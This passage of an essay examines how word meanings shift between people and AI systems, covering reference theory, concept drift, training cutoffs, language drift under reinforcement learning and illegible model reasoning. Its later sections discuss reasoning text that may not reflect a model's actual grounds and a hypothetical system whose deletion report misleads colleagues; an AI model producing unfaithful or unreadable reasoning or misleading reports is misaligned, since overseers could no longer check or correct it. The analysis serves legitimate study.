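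The test favours this result because GPT-5's messages were about eight times as long as people's. People might call a piece "the batman", while GPT-5 wrote of a "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch". Almost any two messages of that length about one piece will share some wording, so the measure could show little effect of shared history. When Wang and colleagues measured how much wording partners reused, however, they found a modest difference between real and artificial GPT-5 pairs. The artificial GPT-5 pairs also always described exactly the same piece, whereas the artificial human pairs described pieces with the same outline but possibly a different colour or size. The results are good evidence that matching words don't establish a pact between two models, but weaker evidence that the models formed no pacts.

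In Kondylidis and colleagues' experiment, pairs with opposite codes failed with a newcomer because their success depended on how those two players had adapted to each other. GPT-5's wording hardly changed with the partner because it came mostly from what the model had already learned. A human pact can also fail with a newcomer, who won't know which basket is "the scary rodent". So a code's failure with a newcomer doesn't show whether the original pair understood each other well or succeeded despite misunderstanding each other.

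### What a correct choice requires

When a matcher picks the right tangram, the director and the matcher have shared reference on that occasion, but only to that particular object. On a board of ten figures, the director's description has to rule out only the other nine.

The partners may still rely on different features, as COREF and its user did with squares. Suppose the director says "leaping dancer" because of a figure's pose, and the matcher picks that figure because of its raised arm. They may not disagree until the experimenter adds a standing figure with a raised arm.

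A wrong choice can be just as hard to interpret. The matcher may have a different concept from the director, or the director may have described the wrong basket. The mixed pairs in Jones and colleagues' second experiment are better evidence of a difference in interpretation, because their messages were as short as those between people and the director had only one figure to describe at a time. Still, the score doesn't show whether the person and the model saw different things in the figure or saw the same thing and described it differently.

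## When human usage changes after the words are written

The partners in these experiments used each other's words within a single session. Many instructions and reports have to work for much longer. By the time someone acts on them, people may believe different things about what the words refer to, have agreed on a new definition, or have started applying the words differently without noticing.

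### Pluto and the word "planet"

Soon after Clyde Tombaugh discovered Pluto in 1930, astronomers estimated that it was about as massive as Earth. They now put its mass at about 0.2% of Earth's. Their concept of Pluto changed a lot, but the name referred to the same body throughout. A report that gave the old estimate in 1931 was therefore about Pluto, and it was already false.

The meaning of "planet" changed by vote in August 2006, when the International Astronomical Union decided that a planet in our solar system must orbit the sun, be massive enough for gravity to make it nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto meets the first two conditions but shares its region with many other icy bodies, so the number of planets fell from nine to eight. The vote changed both the word's intension and its extension.

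The astronomers seem to have made a decision about what "planet" would mean, and a 1999 textbook that counts nine planets seems to have been true as its authors used the word. An externalist might disagree and say that "planet" had always referred to a natural kind, that the astronomers finally described it correctly, and that the textbook was wrong from the start. But about a week before the vote, the union had published a draft definition that would have kept Pluto and raised the number to twelve. Both definitions were compatible with what astronomers knew about the solar system.

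A word's extension can also change without a formal decision. In 1900 an observatory could truthfully report it had hired four computers, because "computer" applied to people who did calculations. Speakers gradually extended the word to machines and then stopped using it for people.

### How a name can move to something else

In 1973 Gareth Evans published a counterexample to the causal theory of reference, which traces a name back through a chain of uses to the thing first given that name. According to Evans, "Madagascar" comes from a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood a report from sailors and applied the name to the island. He meant to follow their usage, so the chain of uses leads back to the mainland. The theory therefore seems to imply that anyone who says "Madagascar" today is talking about the mainland, which is plainly false.

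Evans proposed that a name refers to the dominant source of the information speakers associate with it. After centuries of visits and maps, nearly everything people associate with "Madagascar" comes from the island. Kripke accepted the example and replied that speakers' present intention to refer to the island overrides the older link. Cappelen and Dever's principle for AI systems derives from Evans's proposal.

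Neither answer gives a date for the change. In another of Evans's cases, a nurse accidentally swaps two newborns after their mothers have named them, and nobody ever finds out. Decades later, "Jack" clearly refers to the man everyone calls Jack, although the woman who raised him gave that name to the other baby. Suppose she wrote a will the day after the swap, leaving her house to Jack. She might have meant the baby she had named or the one she was holding, or the name might have partially referred to both, as Field said of Newton's "mass". A lawyer who reads the will fifty years later has no reason to suspect a problem.

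A speaker may be unable to tell that her words have changed reference. Philosophers call such cases *slow switching*, and Tyler Burge discussed them in 1988. Suppose a woman moves from Earth to Putnam's Twin Earth without realising it. At first her word "water" still refers to H₂O. Many externalists hold that after she has spent years drinking the local liquid, XYZ, and talking about it with her neighbours, the word refers to XYZ instead, even though she has noticed no change.

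Burge argued that she still knows what she is thinking at any moment. When she thinks "I am thinking about water", the thought contains the same concept of water that it describes, so she can't be wrong about which concept it is. Paul Boghossian pointed out that she could still make mistakes in reasoning. She remembers swimming in water as a child, learns from a Twin Earth chemist that water is XYZ, and concludes that she swam in XYZ. If "water" refers to H₂O in her memory and to XYZ in the chemist's lesson, the conclusion doesn't follow, but she can't discover this by examining her thoughts.

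Some philosophers reply that her memories switch along with her words. The same claim is harder to accept about a diary. If she wrote on Earth that the water was cold, the entry is about H₂O, whatever she means by "water" when she rereads it.

Peter Ludlow argued in 1995 that such cases occur on Earth, because people move between communities all the time. Many Americans use "endive" for the vegetable that British greengrocers call "chicory". An American cook who moves to Britain and defers to the greengrocer may eventually use "chicory" as the British do, and then buy the wrong vegetable for a recipe she wrote before she moved.

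### Changing the subject

The vote on "planet" was an attempt to make a word more useful. In 1950 Rudolf Carnap had recommended replacing vague everyday concepts with more exact ones, as zoologists did when they stopped counting whales as fish. P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that this changes the subject, because someone puzzled about an everyday concept learns about a different one and is still puzzled about the first. He compared this to giving a physiology textbook to a man who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart.

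Herman Cappelen replied in his 2018 book *Fixing Language* that people can keep talking about the same topic when a word's extension changes. They already do so without drawing exactly the same boundaries. A basketball coach and a primary school teacher may both say that Ann is tall, and we can report that they said the same thing about her, even if they would draw the line for "tall" at different heights. Cappelen gives no formula for how far an extension can change before the topic changes too, and thinks the answer depends on the speakers' purposes.

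His reply is convincing for conversation, since astronomers in 1999 and 2007 were plainly both studying planets. But two statements on a common topic don't necessarily conflict. "Pluto is a planet" could be true in 1999 and "Pluto is not a planet" true in 2007. A common topic also doesn't determine how to carry out an instruction. If a museum director wrote in 1999 that the entrance hall should have a model of every planet, and a builder followed the note in 2007, the director and the builder would have the same topic, but the hall could still lack a model of Pluto.

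### When blue dots become rare

The astronomers knew they were changing a word. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, studied changes that people do not intend and may even try to prevent. In their first experiment, 21 students each saw 1,000 dots, one at a time for half a second, and said whether each was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the other, that share stayed the same for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 6%, where it remained from dot 351 on.

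The first group judged the last 200 dots the same way they had judged the first 200. The second group called more of the mid-range dots blue than they had at the start, including some purple ones.

Further experiments tested whether people could avoid this shift. It still occurred when Levari and colleagues told participants that blue dots would become less common, and when the proportion of blue dots dropped from 50% to 6% all at once. It also occurred when they asked participants to answer consistently, with or without offering $10 to the five most consistent. The coefficient measuring each group's difference from the stable group was 22.0 with no special instructions, 27.8 with the request alone, and 15.3 with the request and the money. The money may have helped somewhat, but the request alone evidently did not. When blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer dots blue.

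The effect also appeared with more complex concepts. As threatening faces became rarer, 48 students began to classify milder faces as threats. Another 84 students decided whether to allow proposed scientific studies. When the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones, such as giving people a plant that causes itching and telling them it cures itching. The seven experiments had 342 participants, all Harvard students.

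One explanation is that people judge things partly by comparison with what they have recently seen. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, describe a theory of this kind called range–frequency theory. A simple version gives each dot the score

*J* = ½*R* + ½*F*,

where *R* is the dot's position in the range, from 0 for the most purple to 1 for the bluest, and *F* is the share of dots that are less blue than it is. Suppose a person says "blue" when *J* is above 0.5. If the dots are spread evenly, *F* equals *R*, so the boundary is at 0.5. If only 6% of the dots come from the blue half, a dot in the purple half is bluer than 0.94 × 2*R* = 1.88*R* of the others. Its score is then 1.44*R*, and the boundary moves to about 0.35.

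Under this rule, the person would call about 35% of the dots blue at the end, even though the share from the blue half had fallen from 50% to 6%. The equal weights are only illustrative, but they show how a shifting boundary can hide most of a decline from anyone reading the person's reports. Albrecht and Spektor cite a later study by Levari in which extending the range of the rarer colour, so that the ambiguous dots kept their relative position, reduced or eliminated the effect, as the theory predicts.

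The effect depends on whether people are told if their answers were right. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot experiment online and analysed the answers of 51 people. Each person did the task once with feedback after every answer and once without. When blue dots became rare, people called more dots blue without feedback, as the students had, but fewer dots blue with it. An experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave a similar reversal, except that people who did the feedback part first showed no shift in the part without feedback.

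Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice that they are rarely answering "blue" and compensate by saying it more, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and become stricter about saying it. This strictness would also explain why people searching simulated airport X-rays miss more weapons when weapons are rare. A reader of old records would therefore need to know whether anyone was correcting the people who made them.

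The effect is not universal. Albrecht and Spektor cite experiments in which young women's judgments of body size shifted when thin bodies became more or less common. Young men's judgments shifted with the prevalence of muscular bodies but not of thin ones. The FORRT page *Prevalence-induced concept change* lists the original experiments as a candidate for replication and includes a call for collaborators.

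Whether the meaning of "blue" changed depends on one's view of reference. If each participant's own sorting determines the word's extension, that extension grew during the experiment. An externalist would say that the extension stayed the same and the participants began to misapply the word. Either way, a participant's answer of "blue" is weaker evidence about the dot's colour at dot 900 than at dot 100.

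### Whether AI systems shift in the same way

Albrecht and Spektor tested a small neural network that takes account of the order of its inputs. They trained it on numbers between 0 and 1, labelled "low" or "high", and made high numbers rare halfway through. On a test sequence with few high numbers, it identified only 61% of them and labelled the rest low. Levari and colleagues' participants had shifted in the opposite direction. But the network learned from correct labels, a form of feedback, and people given feedback also become more reluctant to report the rarer category. The result may therefore reflect the training method more than a difference between people and machines. The network was also far simpler than a language model.

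Studies of language models have mostly varied the other items in a prompt or conversation. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had 12 models judge code, online comments and meals, either in a new conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions. When 90% of the earlier answers were the same, the next answer changed by about five percentage points on average, and by more when the model was unsure. Temkit writes that the models moved towards the prevailing answer, but the average score is negative, which by Temkit's own definition means they moved away from it. A comparison with people depends on the direction, because people moved away from the prevailing answer when they had no feedback.

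Some evidence suggests that language models' judgments shift in a similar way to people's. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which language models gave documents lower relevance scores just after judging highly relevant ones. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) found that sorting the same 2,000 items into new random groups of 25 changed 11% to 22% of five small models' decisions about harmful comments and students' answers. One model marked an answer correct when judging it alone, partly correct in two groups and correct again in a third. Because the regrouping was random, the study didn't test what happens as a category becomes rare, but it does show that a model can apply "correct" or "harmful" differently to the same item within a single day's records.

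### One survey, two questions

Sometimes the words of a report stay the same because its readers don't notice the underlying question has changed. Since September 2023, the US Census Bureau has asked businesses about their use of AI. It originally asked whether a firm had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. *AI and Employment* (2026), Society Speaks' repost of an article by the economist Alex Tabarrok, reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7% at the start to about 10% by late 2025.

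In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI in any business function, such as marketing or accounts. In their analysis of the survey for the bureau, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI in this sense between November 2025 and January 2026. A headline writer could describe both the 10% and the 18% as the share of American firms "using AI", and a chart that joined them would show growth of 80% within a few months.

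Most of that growth probably comes from the change in the question. Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that the share measured by the old question grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. At that rate, two months of growth would have taken it from 10% to about 11%. The other seven points would then come from firms that the old question left out. Poleg, who charts the survey online, uses only results from the new question.

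Both figures can be true. But suppose an investor had told an AI system in the summer of 2025 to alert her when 15% of American firms used AI. The system would have alerted her that winter, mainly because the Census Bureau had changed its question.

### A standing instruction

The consequences are worse when an AI system acts without asking. Suppose a company counts an account as inactive if nobody has logged in for 12 months. A manager tells an AI system to delete inactive accounts whenever storage runs low. Later, after complaints from customers who log in only occasionally, the company raises the limit to 24 months, but nobody changes the instruction. Storage then runs low for the first time, and the system deletes 1,200 accounts using the 12-month rule.

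Of these, 700 had gone unused for more than 24 months and 500 for between 12 and 24 months. By the company's current definition, the 500 should not have been deleted, so the precision of the deletions is 700/1,200, or 58%. If the company has 100,000 accounts, the two definitions classify 99.5% of them the same way, the same rate as in the office with the personal data.

A change in the other direction would have done less damage. If the limit had fallen from 24 months to 12, the system would have deleted 700 accounts and left 500 that the company now wanted to remove. The company could still delete those 500 later.

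The system may not have misunderstood the instruction. When the manager wrote it, "inactive" could have meant "unused for 12 months" or "inactive by whatever definition the company has at the time". The two intensions picked out the same accounts until the company changed its policy, so no test on existing accounts could have shown which one the system was following. The manager may never have considered the difference. Contract lawyers deal with this by stating whether a reference to another document includes later amendments.

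The system's report can also mislead. If the system records that it deleted 1,200 inactive accounts, the statement is true by the old definition, but a colleague who joined after the change will conclude that nobody had used any of them for two years and will see no need to restore the 500.

### Training cutoffs and older usage

The company's definition was probably never in the AI system's training data. A language model learns how ordinary words are used from that data, which ends at a date called the training cutoff. Later changes in usage can reach the model only through further training or through text that someone gives it, such as a web page or a policy document.

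A model's usage doesn't necessarily match human usage at its training cutoff. Suppose people wrote about planets at a steady rate for the ten years before the cutoff, and astronomers changed the definition one year before it. Nine-tenths of the text from those years would use the old definition. A model can partly overcome this because many articles explained that Pluto was no longer a planet, and it can learn from them that the older texts are out of date. If nobody writes about a change, the model doesn't have this evidence.

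Researchers have measured a similar lag in what models know. In *Dated Data* (2024), Jeffrey Cheng and colleagues tested which versions of Wikipedia articles models predicted best. For many models, these versions were considerably older than the stated cutoff, partly because recent collections of web pages contain a lot of old text. *Set the Clock* (2024), by Bowen Zhao and colleagues, reported that Llama 2 mostly answered questions with facts from earlier years, such as 2019, although its training text ran to 2022. Both studies tested older models, and neither tested word meanings. They make it plausible that models also favour older usage, but they don't show how often this happens.

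Developers can continue training a model on newer text, but the model may forget some concepts while it acquires others, an effect that *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (2026) examines. Giving a model recent documents helps only if the model can identify which usage each one follows. Older usage can be an advantage, since a model that still counted Pluto as a planet would correctly interpret the museum director's note from 1999.

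### "Reasoning" in talk about AI

The vocabulary for AI has been changing while developers collect text about it. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) compares everyday and technical senses of several terms. In a well-known paper on "chain-of-thought" prompting, for example, "reasoning" means that a model writes intermediate steps before its answer. The paper leaves open whether the model is really reasoning, but its title says that the method elicits reasoning. Later technical reports adopted the word, and some systems now have a "thinking" setting that makes them write longer responses. "Alignment" similarly suggests harmony with human values, while developers often measure it by how well a model satisfies a particular set of recorded preferences.

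LaCroix and colleagues argue that companies benefit from this ambiguity. The everyday sense attracts interest and investment, and if someone challenges the claim, the company can say it meant the technical one. They add that this can happen even if nobody intends to mislead. Some of the ambiguity comes from ordinary borrowing, as when physicists gave "work" a technical meaning. But physicists rarely gain when the public confuses the two senses of "work", whereas a company that sells a "reasoning" system may gain from similar confusion about "reasoning".

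The biggest change is in what people can infer from the word "reasoning". Suppose a hospital wrote a rule in 2019 that no computer system may recommend a treatment unless it shows its reasoning, so that doctors could see the grounds on which the system based its recommendation. In 2026 a supplier offers a system that displays several paragraphs under the heading "reasoning" before each recommendation. The system complies in the technical sense of the word, but it complies in the sense the hospital meant only if those paragraphs contain the actual grounds for the recommendation, which the heading doesn't establish.

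## How training changes the words AI systems use

Even if the supplier's paragraphs of "reasoning" contain the grounds for a recommendation, they help the doctors only if the words mean what the doctors think they mean. A language model starts out with a strong tendency to use words as people do, but later stages of training can weaken that tendency.

In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection written mostly by people. When a passage describes a tree whose leaves have a lopsided base and then names the tree, the model will predict the name better if it uses "elm" where human writers would. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) argue in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that a model should therefore come to give words the meanings people give them. Supervised training on worked solutions has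 a similar effect, because the model has to reproduce the explanation as well as the answer.

Developers also train models to reason in a different way. They set a problem, let the model write as much as it likes, and reward it only if its final answer is right. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable reward. If *x* is the problem, *z* is the text the model writes before answering and *y* is the right answer, the training raises

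π(*y* | *x*) = Σ π(*z* | *x*) π(*y* | *x*, *z*),

where the sum covers every possible text *z*. This is the model's total chance of reaching the right answer by any route. Nothing in the formula depends on whether a person could follow *z*. A model that writes "half of 40 is 20" and one that writes "the elm of 40 is 20" earn the same reward if they are right equally often.

But training that doesn't reward models for keeping human usage does not necessarily push them to abandon it. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues judged that reasoning training still shaped models' text less than learning from human writing did, and they expected the text to remain readable. They warned that this could change if developers greatly scaled up reinforcement learning.

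### Programs that adapted to each other

Researchers call it *language drift* when a system's language moves away from human usage, and they first studied it in much smaller programs. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, had a speaker program describe one of two similar cartoon scenes so that a listener program could pick it out. When the speaker had only learned to imitate human captions, the listener program chose correctly 77% of the time and people 78%. Further training that rewarded only the listener program's correct choices raised its accuracy to 82% but lowered people's to 62%. A speaker that had never seen human captions reached 98% with its listener program, while people who read its messages could only guess.

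Training sometimes damaged grammar. One speaker, for example, repeated the word "camping" over and over. Another wrote that a tent was in the tree when it was on the ground. Lazaridou and colleagues interpret this as a shift in the meaning of "tree" to "ground", but one sentence isn't enough to tell a new meaning from a mistake.

In a further test, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the scene. It once chose "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both scenes, and its partner still picked the right one. The sentence was true, and "hat" may still have applied to the same things, but the partner had learned to infer more from the sentence than a person would, perhaps that the hat was yellow. As training adjusted more parts of the two programs, the partner's success at picking the right scene rose from 88% to 96%, while people's fell from 92% to 88%.

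Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, worked out when such training reverses the meaning of a signal. In their simplest game, an instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue", and an executor pushes a button. Red is right for the triangle and blue for the square. Let *a* be the probability that the instructor sends the message that is correct in English, and *b* the probability that the executor does what the message means in English. Two reversals cancel out, so the pair succeeds with probability

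*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

Training in small steps raises *a* when *b* is above one half and lowers it when *b* is below one half, and *a* affects *b* in the same way. Jacob and colleagues proved that if *a* + *b* starts below 1, the pair ends up with the reversed code. For example, if *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.7, the executor usually follows English at first but learns to push blue when it reads "push red".

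They also proved that a second task can prevent this. Suppose the same executor also works with another instructor, in a game where the correct buttons are swapped, and both instructors start with the same habits. At first their influences on the executor cancel out, while each instructor adapts to the executor's existing usage. If the executor initially follows English more often than not, it continues to do so. The proof covers only this very simple game, but it suggests why a word with many uses might be harder to shift than a word with only one.

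### Drift as distance from human language

In October 2026, two researchers tried to establish how far this reasoning applies to language models. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define a model's drift as its expected Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from human language:

LD(π) = E[Σ *P*(*r* | *x*) ln(*P*(*r* | *x*)/π(*r* | *x*))].

Here *r* is a complete reply, including the reasoning and the answer, *P* is the probability that people would write it in response to the prompt *x*, and π is the probability that the model would. We take the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities for each reply, average it over the replies people would write, and then average the result over the prompts people would write (E). Drift is zero if the model's probabilities match people's exactly.

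Suppose people give one reply to a prompt 90% of the time and a different reply the other 10%. A model that gives each reply half the time has a drift of about 0.37. A model that gives the common reply 99.9% of the time also has a drift of about 0.37, because it has almost dropped the rarer one. A model that never gave the rarer reply would have infinite drift.

Nobody knows the true probabilities for human language, so the definition is useful for proofs but not for direct measurement. It also counts changes in style as well as meaning. Sullivan and Koller compare an example of the prose style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", with the plain English "Only owners can merge". Programmers already use "land" for merging code, so a reader who knows the slang would learn the same thing from either sentence.

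Sullivan and Koller prove three results:

- **Rewarding only final answers permits unlimited drift.** They imagine a model that answers every problem correctly after writing the text that people would be least likely to write. Mixing more and more of this model into the original one never lowers the reward, while the drift grows without limit.
- **Supervised training limits drift.** The training examples include the reasoning. A model that gets no worse at predicting them can't come to treat them as almost impossible, and the examples themselves are a fixed distance from human language.
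- **Limiting drift limits reward.** However much drift developers allow, allowing enough extra drift would make a higher reward possible.

The result about unlimited drift shows only that such drift is possible. It covers any sequence of models in which the reward never falls, including sequences that no training method would produce. Sullivan and Koller say that this kind of training allows drift but doesn't necessarily cause it. They also cite *RL's Razor*, a 2026 paper by Shenfeld and colleagues, which holds that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model.

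The limit for supervised training may also be too high to be useful. It depends partly on the largest ratio of a reply's probability in human language to its probability in the training examples. If each word of a 100-word reply were twice as likely in human language as in the examples, the ratio for that reply would be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

Although the result about reward seems the most troubling, it does not show that developers must choose between capable models and readable ones, because better answers alone are enough to satisfy the theorem. People sometimes give wrong answers, so a model that never does has infinite drift by definition, even if it writes only ordinary English.

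Sullivan and Koller accept that the extra drift can come entirely from the answers, but they still count it as language drift. They argue that if people usually reason wrongly about a hard problem, and a model copies their reasoning but gives the right answer, the reasoning must have changed its meaning. However, the model could instead write correct reasoning that few people would write, and write it more often than people do. The proof allows for this because it assumes that people have some chance of writing every possible text. The words would keep their meanings, just as a mathematics teacher means the same thing by "half" as her pupils do, even though she makes fewer mistakes.

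Some practical evidence points to a trade-off between readability and performance. Sullivan and Koller report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, switched between English and Chinese in its reasoning, and that a penalty for switching made the text more readable but reduced performance. Bilingual people also switch languages without changing what their words mean, so this result shows the effect of restricting style. Whether a restriction reduces performance also depends on who must understand the message. In the game with cartoon scenes, one speaker learned from reward only how to choose among captions from a fixed captioning program. It scored 83% with its partner, lower than the speaker that had never seen human captions, but 86% with people, much higher than that speaker.

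### Guessing the answer from part of the reasoning

Sullivan and Koller compared the two kinds of training on small versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with worked solutions, and trained each model five times with each method, using different random seeds.

The researchers couldn't calculate drift, so they measured how legible the models' reasoning was to three other small models. They cut each solution off at ten points, from the beginning to nine-tenths of the way through, and had the three models predict the final answer without seeing the problem. A prediction counted as right if it matched the answer in the full solution, even if that answer was wrong.

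| Model | Accuracy before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised training | Difference in legibility to other models | Difference in legibility between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 2% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | 1% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 20% | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.56 |

The last two columns summarise the gap between two curves, one for each kind of training, and are not percentages. A negative number means the text was less legible after reinforcement learning than after supervised training.

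Wrong solutions may be harder to follow than right ones, and the reinforcement-trained Llama and Gemma models made more mistakes. Sullivan and Koller therefore repeated the comparison with versions of the models that were about equally accurate. The differences were −0.28 for Llama, −0.18 for Gemma and 0.01 for Qwen, so accuracy doesn't explain the result.

Sullivan and Koller think Qwen was different because it could often solve the problems before training. It would give the right answer but then carry on, inventing and answering further problems. Since only the last answer counted, about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had to learn to solve the problems, and Sullivan and Koller suggest that new ways of writing emerged as a side effect. This explanation is reasonable, but it rests on three models and one dataset, and Qwen differed from the others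 in more than its initial skill.

The legibility scores don't show that words changed their meaning, because a solution that leaves the decisive calculation until late is harder to predict from its first half even if every word in it is ordinary. In Sullivan and Koller's published examples, the reinforcement-trained Llama often restates the facts of the problem before using them. The supervised models also imitated human solutions similar to ones the readers may have seen in their own training. Because the readers were models, the scores don't establish how well people could follow the text.

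The examples are closer to evidence about meaning. In one problem, John takes his newly adopted dog to a groomer who charges $100 and gives him a 30% discount. The reinforcement-trained Llama writes that the total cost of the dog is $100 and that its cost after the discount is $70, then correctly answers that the grooming costs $70. Sullivan and Koller interpret this as a change in what the words refer to, but it could also be careless phrasing. A problem that gave separate prices for the dog and the grooming would help show which it was.

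In another problem, Lily made 50 friends and Amy made 20 more than Lily. The reinforcement-trained Gemma correctly wrote that Amy has 70 friends, then that "Lily's total friends is 50 + 50 = 100", and then added 20 to reach the right total of 120. It may have used "Lily's total friends" to mean both girls' friends combined, before Amy's extra 20. But Gemma solved only 12% of the problems, so a lucky mistake is at least as likely. Either way, the reward would encourage the sentence because the answer was right, even though anyone who read it literally would believe that Lily has 100 friends.

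Separate reinforcement-trained runs of Llama and Gemma were also less legible to one another than separate supervised runs were, even at equal accuracy (differences of −0.15 and −0.14). Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifted in its own direction, which would mean that even a model with the same training might be a poor guide to another's reasoning. But these texts were also less legible to outside readers, so they may have revealed less about the answer until near the end. A better test of private usage would be whether each run predicts its own answers from partial text better than other runs with the same training do. Sullivan and Koller measured the probability each run gave its own answer at different points in its text, but the run could also see the problem, so those results aren't comparable.

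### Reasoning that people can't read

Larger models sometimes write much stranger text. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a fragment of GPT-5's reasoning from an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The fragment includes the phrase "Ear illusions" shortly before the model announces its final code. They also describe a 2025 study by Jose, who found illegible passages within otherwise valid reasoning from leading models. When Jose removed these passages, the models performed considerably worse. Sullivan and Koller take this as a sign that the passages were legible to the models.

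The passages probably had some effect, but the words in them may not have stood for anything, because extra text can give a model more steps in which to calculate, whatever the text contains. Sullivan and Koller tested this in their own small models by replacing each solution with one of similar length from a different problem. The original answer became less probable in every run, so the particular words mattered. However, these were readable solutions to school problems, and the result may not apply to "Ear illusions".

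Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe another test, which replaces a model's reasoning with a paraphrase that means the same to people. If the model does just as well, it was probably relying on the meaning people would recognise. If it does worse, the original may have contained something the paraphrase lost. But unfamiliar wording can also reduce performance, and deleting passages carries a similar risk, so in a 2025 study Roger first trained models briefly on the reasoning texts. The test also requires text that people understand, and nobody knows what would count as a paraphrase of a phrase like "Ear illusions".

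### Word use among AI agents

The words around a term can also change quickly in a community of AI systems whose training has finished. MoltBook is an online forum where AI agents, which are programs built on language models, post and reply to each other. Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*, compared its first eight weeks with two human forums, Reddit and the Taiwanese bulletin board PTT. They represented each word by a vector based on the words that appeared near it, and measured how far the vector moved from one period to the next. The average distance was 0.226 on MoltBook, 0.120 on Reddit and 0.111 on PTT.

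One of the words was "crustafarian", meaning a follower of a religion that agents on the site had founded. More than 500 agents adopted it. At first, the words closest to it included "tenets", and later they included "scripture" and "taoism".

Lin and colleagues also tested whether words that moved a lot in one period tended to move a lot in the next. The average correlation was 0.313 on Reddit and 0.167 on MoltBook, where it was no higher than they would expect with the weeks in random order. They suggest that people carry conventions from one conversation to the next, while MoltBook's conversations leave the agents' underlying models unchanged.

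MoltBook's age may explain some of the difference. Lin and colleagues also studied a new Reddit forum, where words moved by an average of 0.461 in the first eight weeks, twice as far as on MoltBook. They set this figure aside because the forum was growing rapidly, but MoltBook was also new. The new forum's correlation was 0.082, lower than MoltBook's, although it did depend on the order of the weeks.

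A change in which words appear near a term is also weak evidence that the term now applies to different things. If agents began comparing their religion with older ones, "crustafarian" would appear near "taoism" more often but still apply to the same agents.

### When a new model receives an old instruction

A user may also see words used differently because the provider has replaced the model. Jacob and colleagues tested something similar in a strategy game, where an instructor program chose from 500 common English instructions and an executor program carried them out. Both programs first learned from human players, then trained together with a reward only for winning. The executor sometimes built a different unit from the one named in the instruction. The meaning of "swordman" shifted most, towards the spearman. Spearmen were slightly stronger in the game, so misinterpreting the word could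 help the pair win.

They then replaced the instructor with one that had only imitated people. The executor's win rate fell from 65.7% to 48.4%. This drop exaggerates the misunderstanding, because the replacement was probably a worse strategist too. A fairer comparison is with an executor that had trained on three versions of the game, each with its own instructor. It won 10.8 percentage points more often than the first executor when both had familiar instructors, and 12.3 points more often when both had the replacement. With three times as much training, its lead was 3.7 points with familiar instructors and 8.0 with the replacement. These results modestly support the idea that varied training makes an executor easier for a new partner to instruct.

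Those programs are much simpler than current language models, but language models can also apply the same labels differently, as eight models did with the news from Russian television. Successive versions of one company's model may differ less than those eight, but a user can't assume they apply an instruction the same way.

Suppose the office manager's AI system reports every month how many of her 100,000 files contain personal data. She would count 1,000. The old model counts those and 500 others, while the new model counts only 500 of her 1,000. Each model's labels match hers on 99.5% of the files, so a test of overall agreement would give both models the same score. But when the new model replaced the old one, the monthly figure would fall from 1,500 to 500, and she might think her staff had been deleting files.

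## How differences in meaning are found and repaired

The office manager whose monthly count fell from 1,500 files to 500 has several ways to find out why. The easiest is to ask the AI system what it counts as personal data.

### From definitions to dated instructions

Asking for a definition takes one question and can expose any difference that the system puts into words. If the new model defines personal data as the names and addresses of customers, the manager learns that the definition leaves out her staff. But if it defines personal data as "information about an identifiable person", she will probably agree, and the two could still disagree about whether a file that lists only staff ID numbers counts. In Durstewitz and Buehler's study, even people's own definitions were a poor guide to which examples they found typical.

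Testing borderline cases takes more work, because someone has to find them and judge each one. A random sample of 100 files would probably include no mismatch. If the manager still has the old model, she can run both models on all 100,000 files and open only the 1,000 that they label differently. She disagrees with one of the models on each of these, so reading ten or twenty would probably show her what changed. She would still miss any mistake that both models make.

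The cases can be hypothetical. The manager who told a system to delete inactive accounts could have asked what it would do with an account unused for 18 months if the company raised its limit to 24 months. The answer would have indicated which of the two readings of her instruction the system was using. But a system may not do what it says it would do, and she would have had to think of the question.

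Asking for reasons takes longer, because someone has to read a reason for each case. Reasons can show that two parties reach the same answer on different grounds, as COREF and its user did with squares. They can also explain a mismatch, as they did when a model counted symptoms as a stated diagnosis. But the reason a system gives may not be what produced its answer, and a plausible reason may lead someone to abandon a correct judgment. The manager can test the reason. If the reason given for flagging a letter is a home address, she can remove the address and resubmit the letter. If the system still flags it, the reason was at best incomplete.

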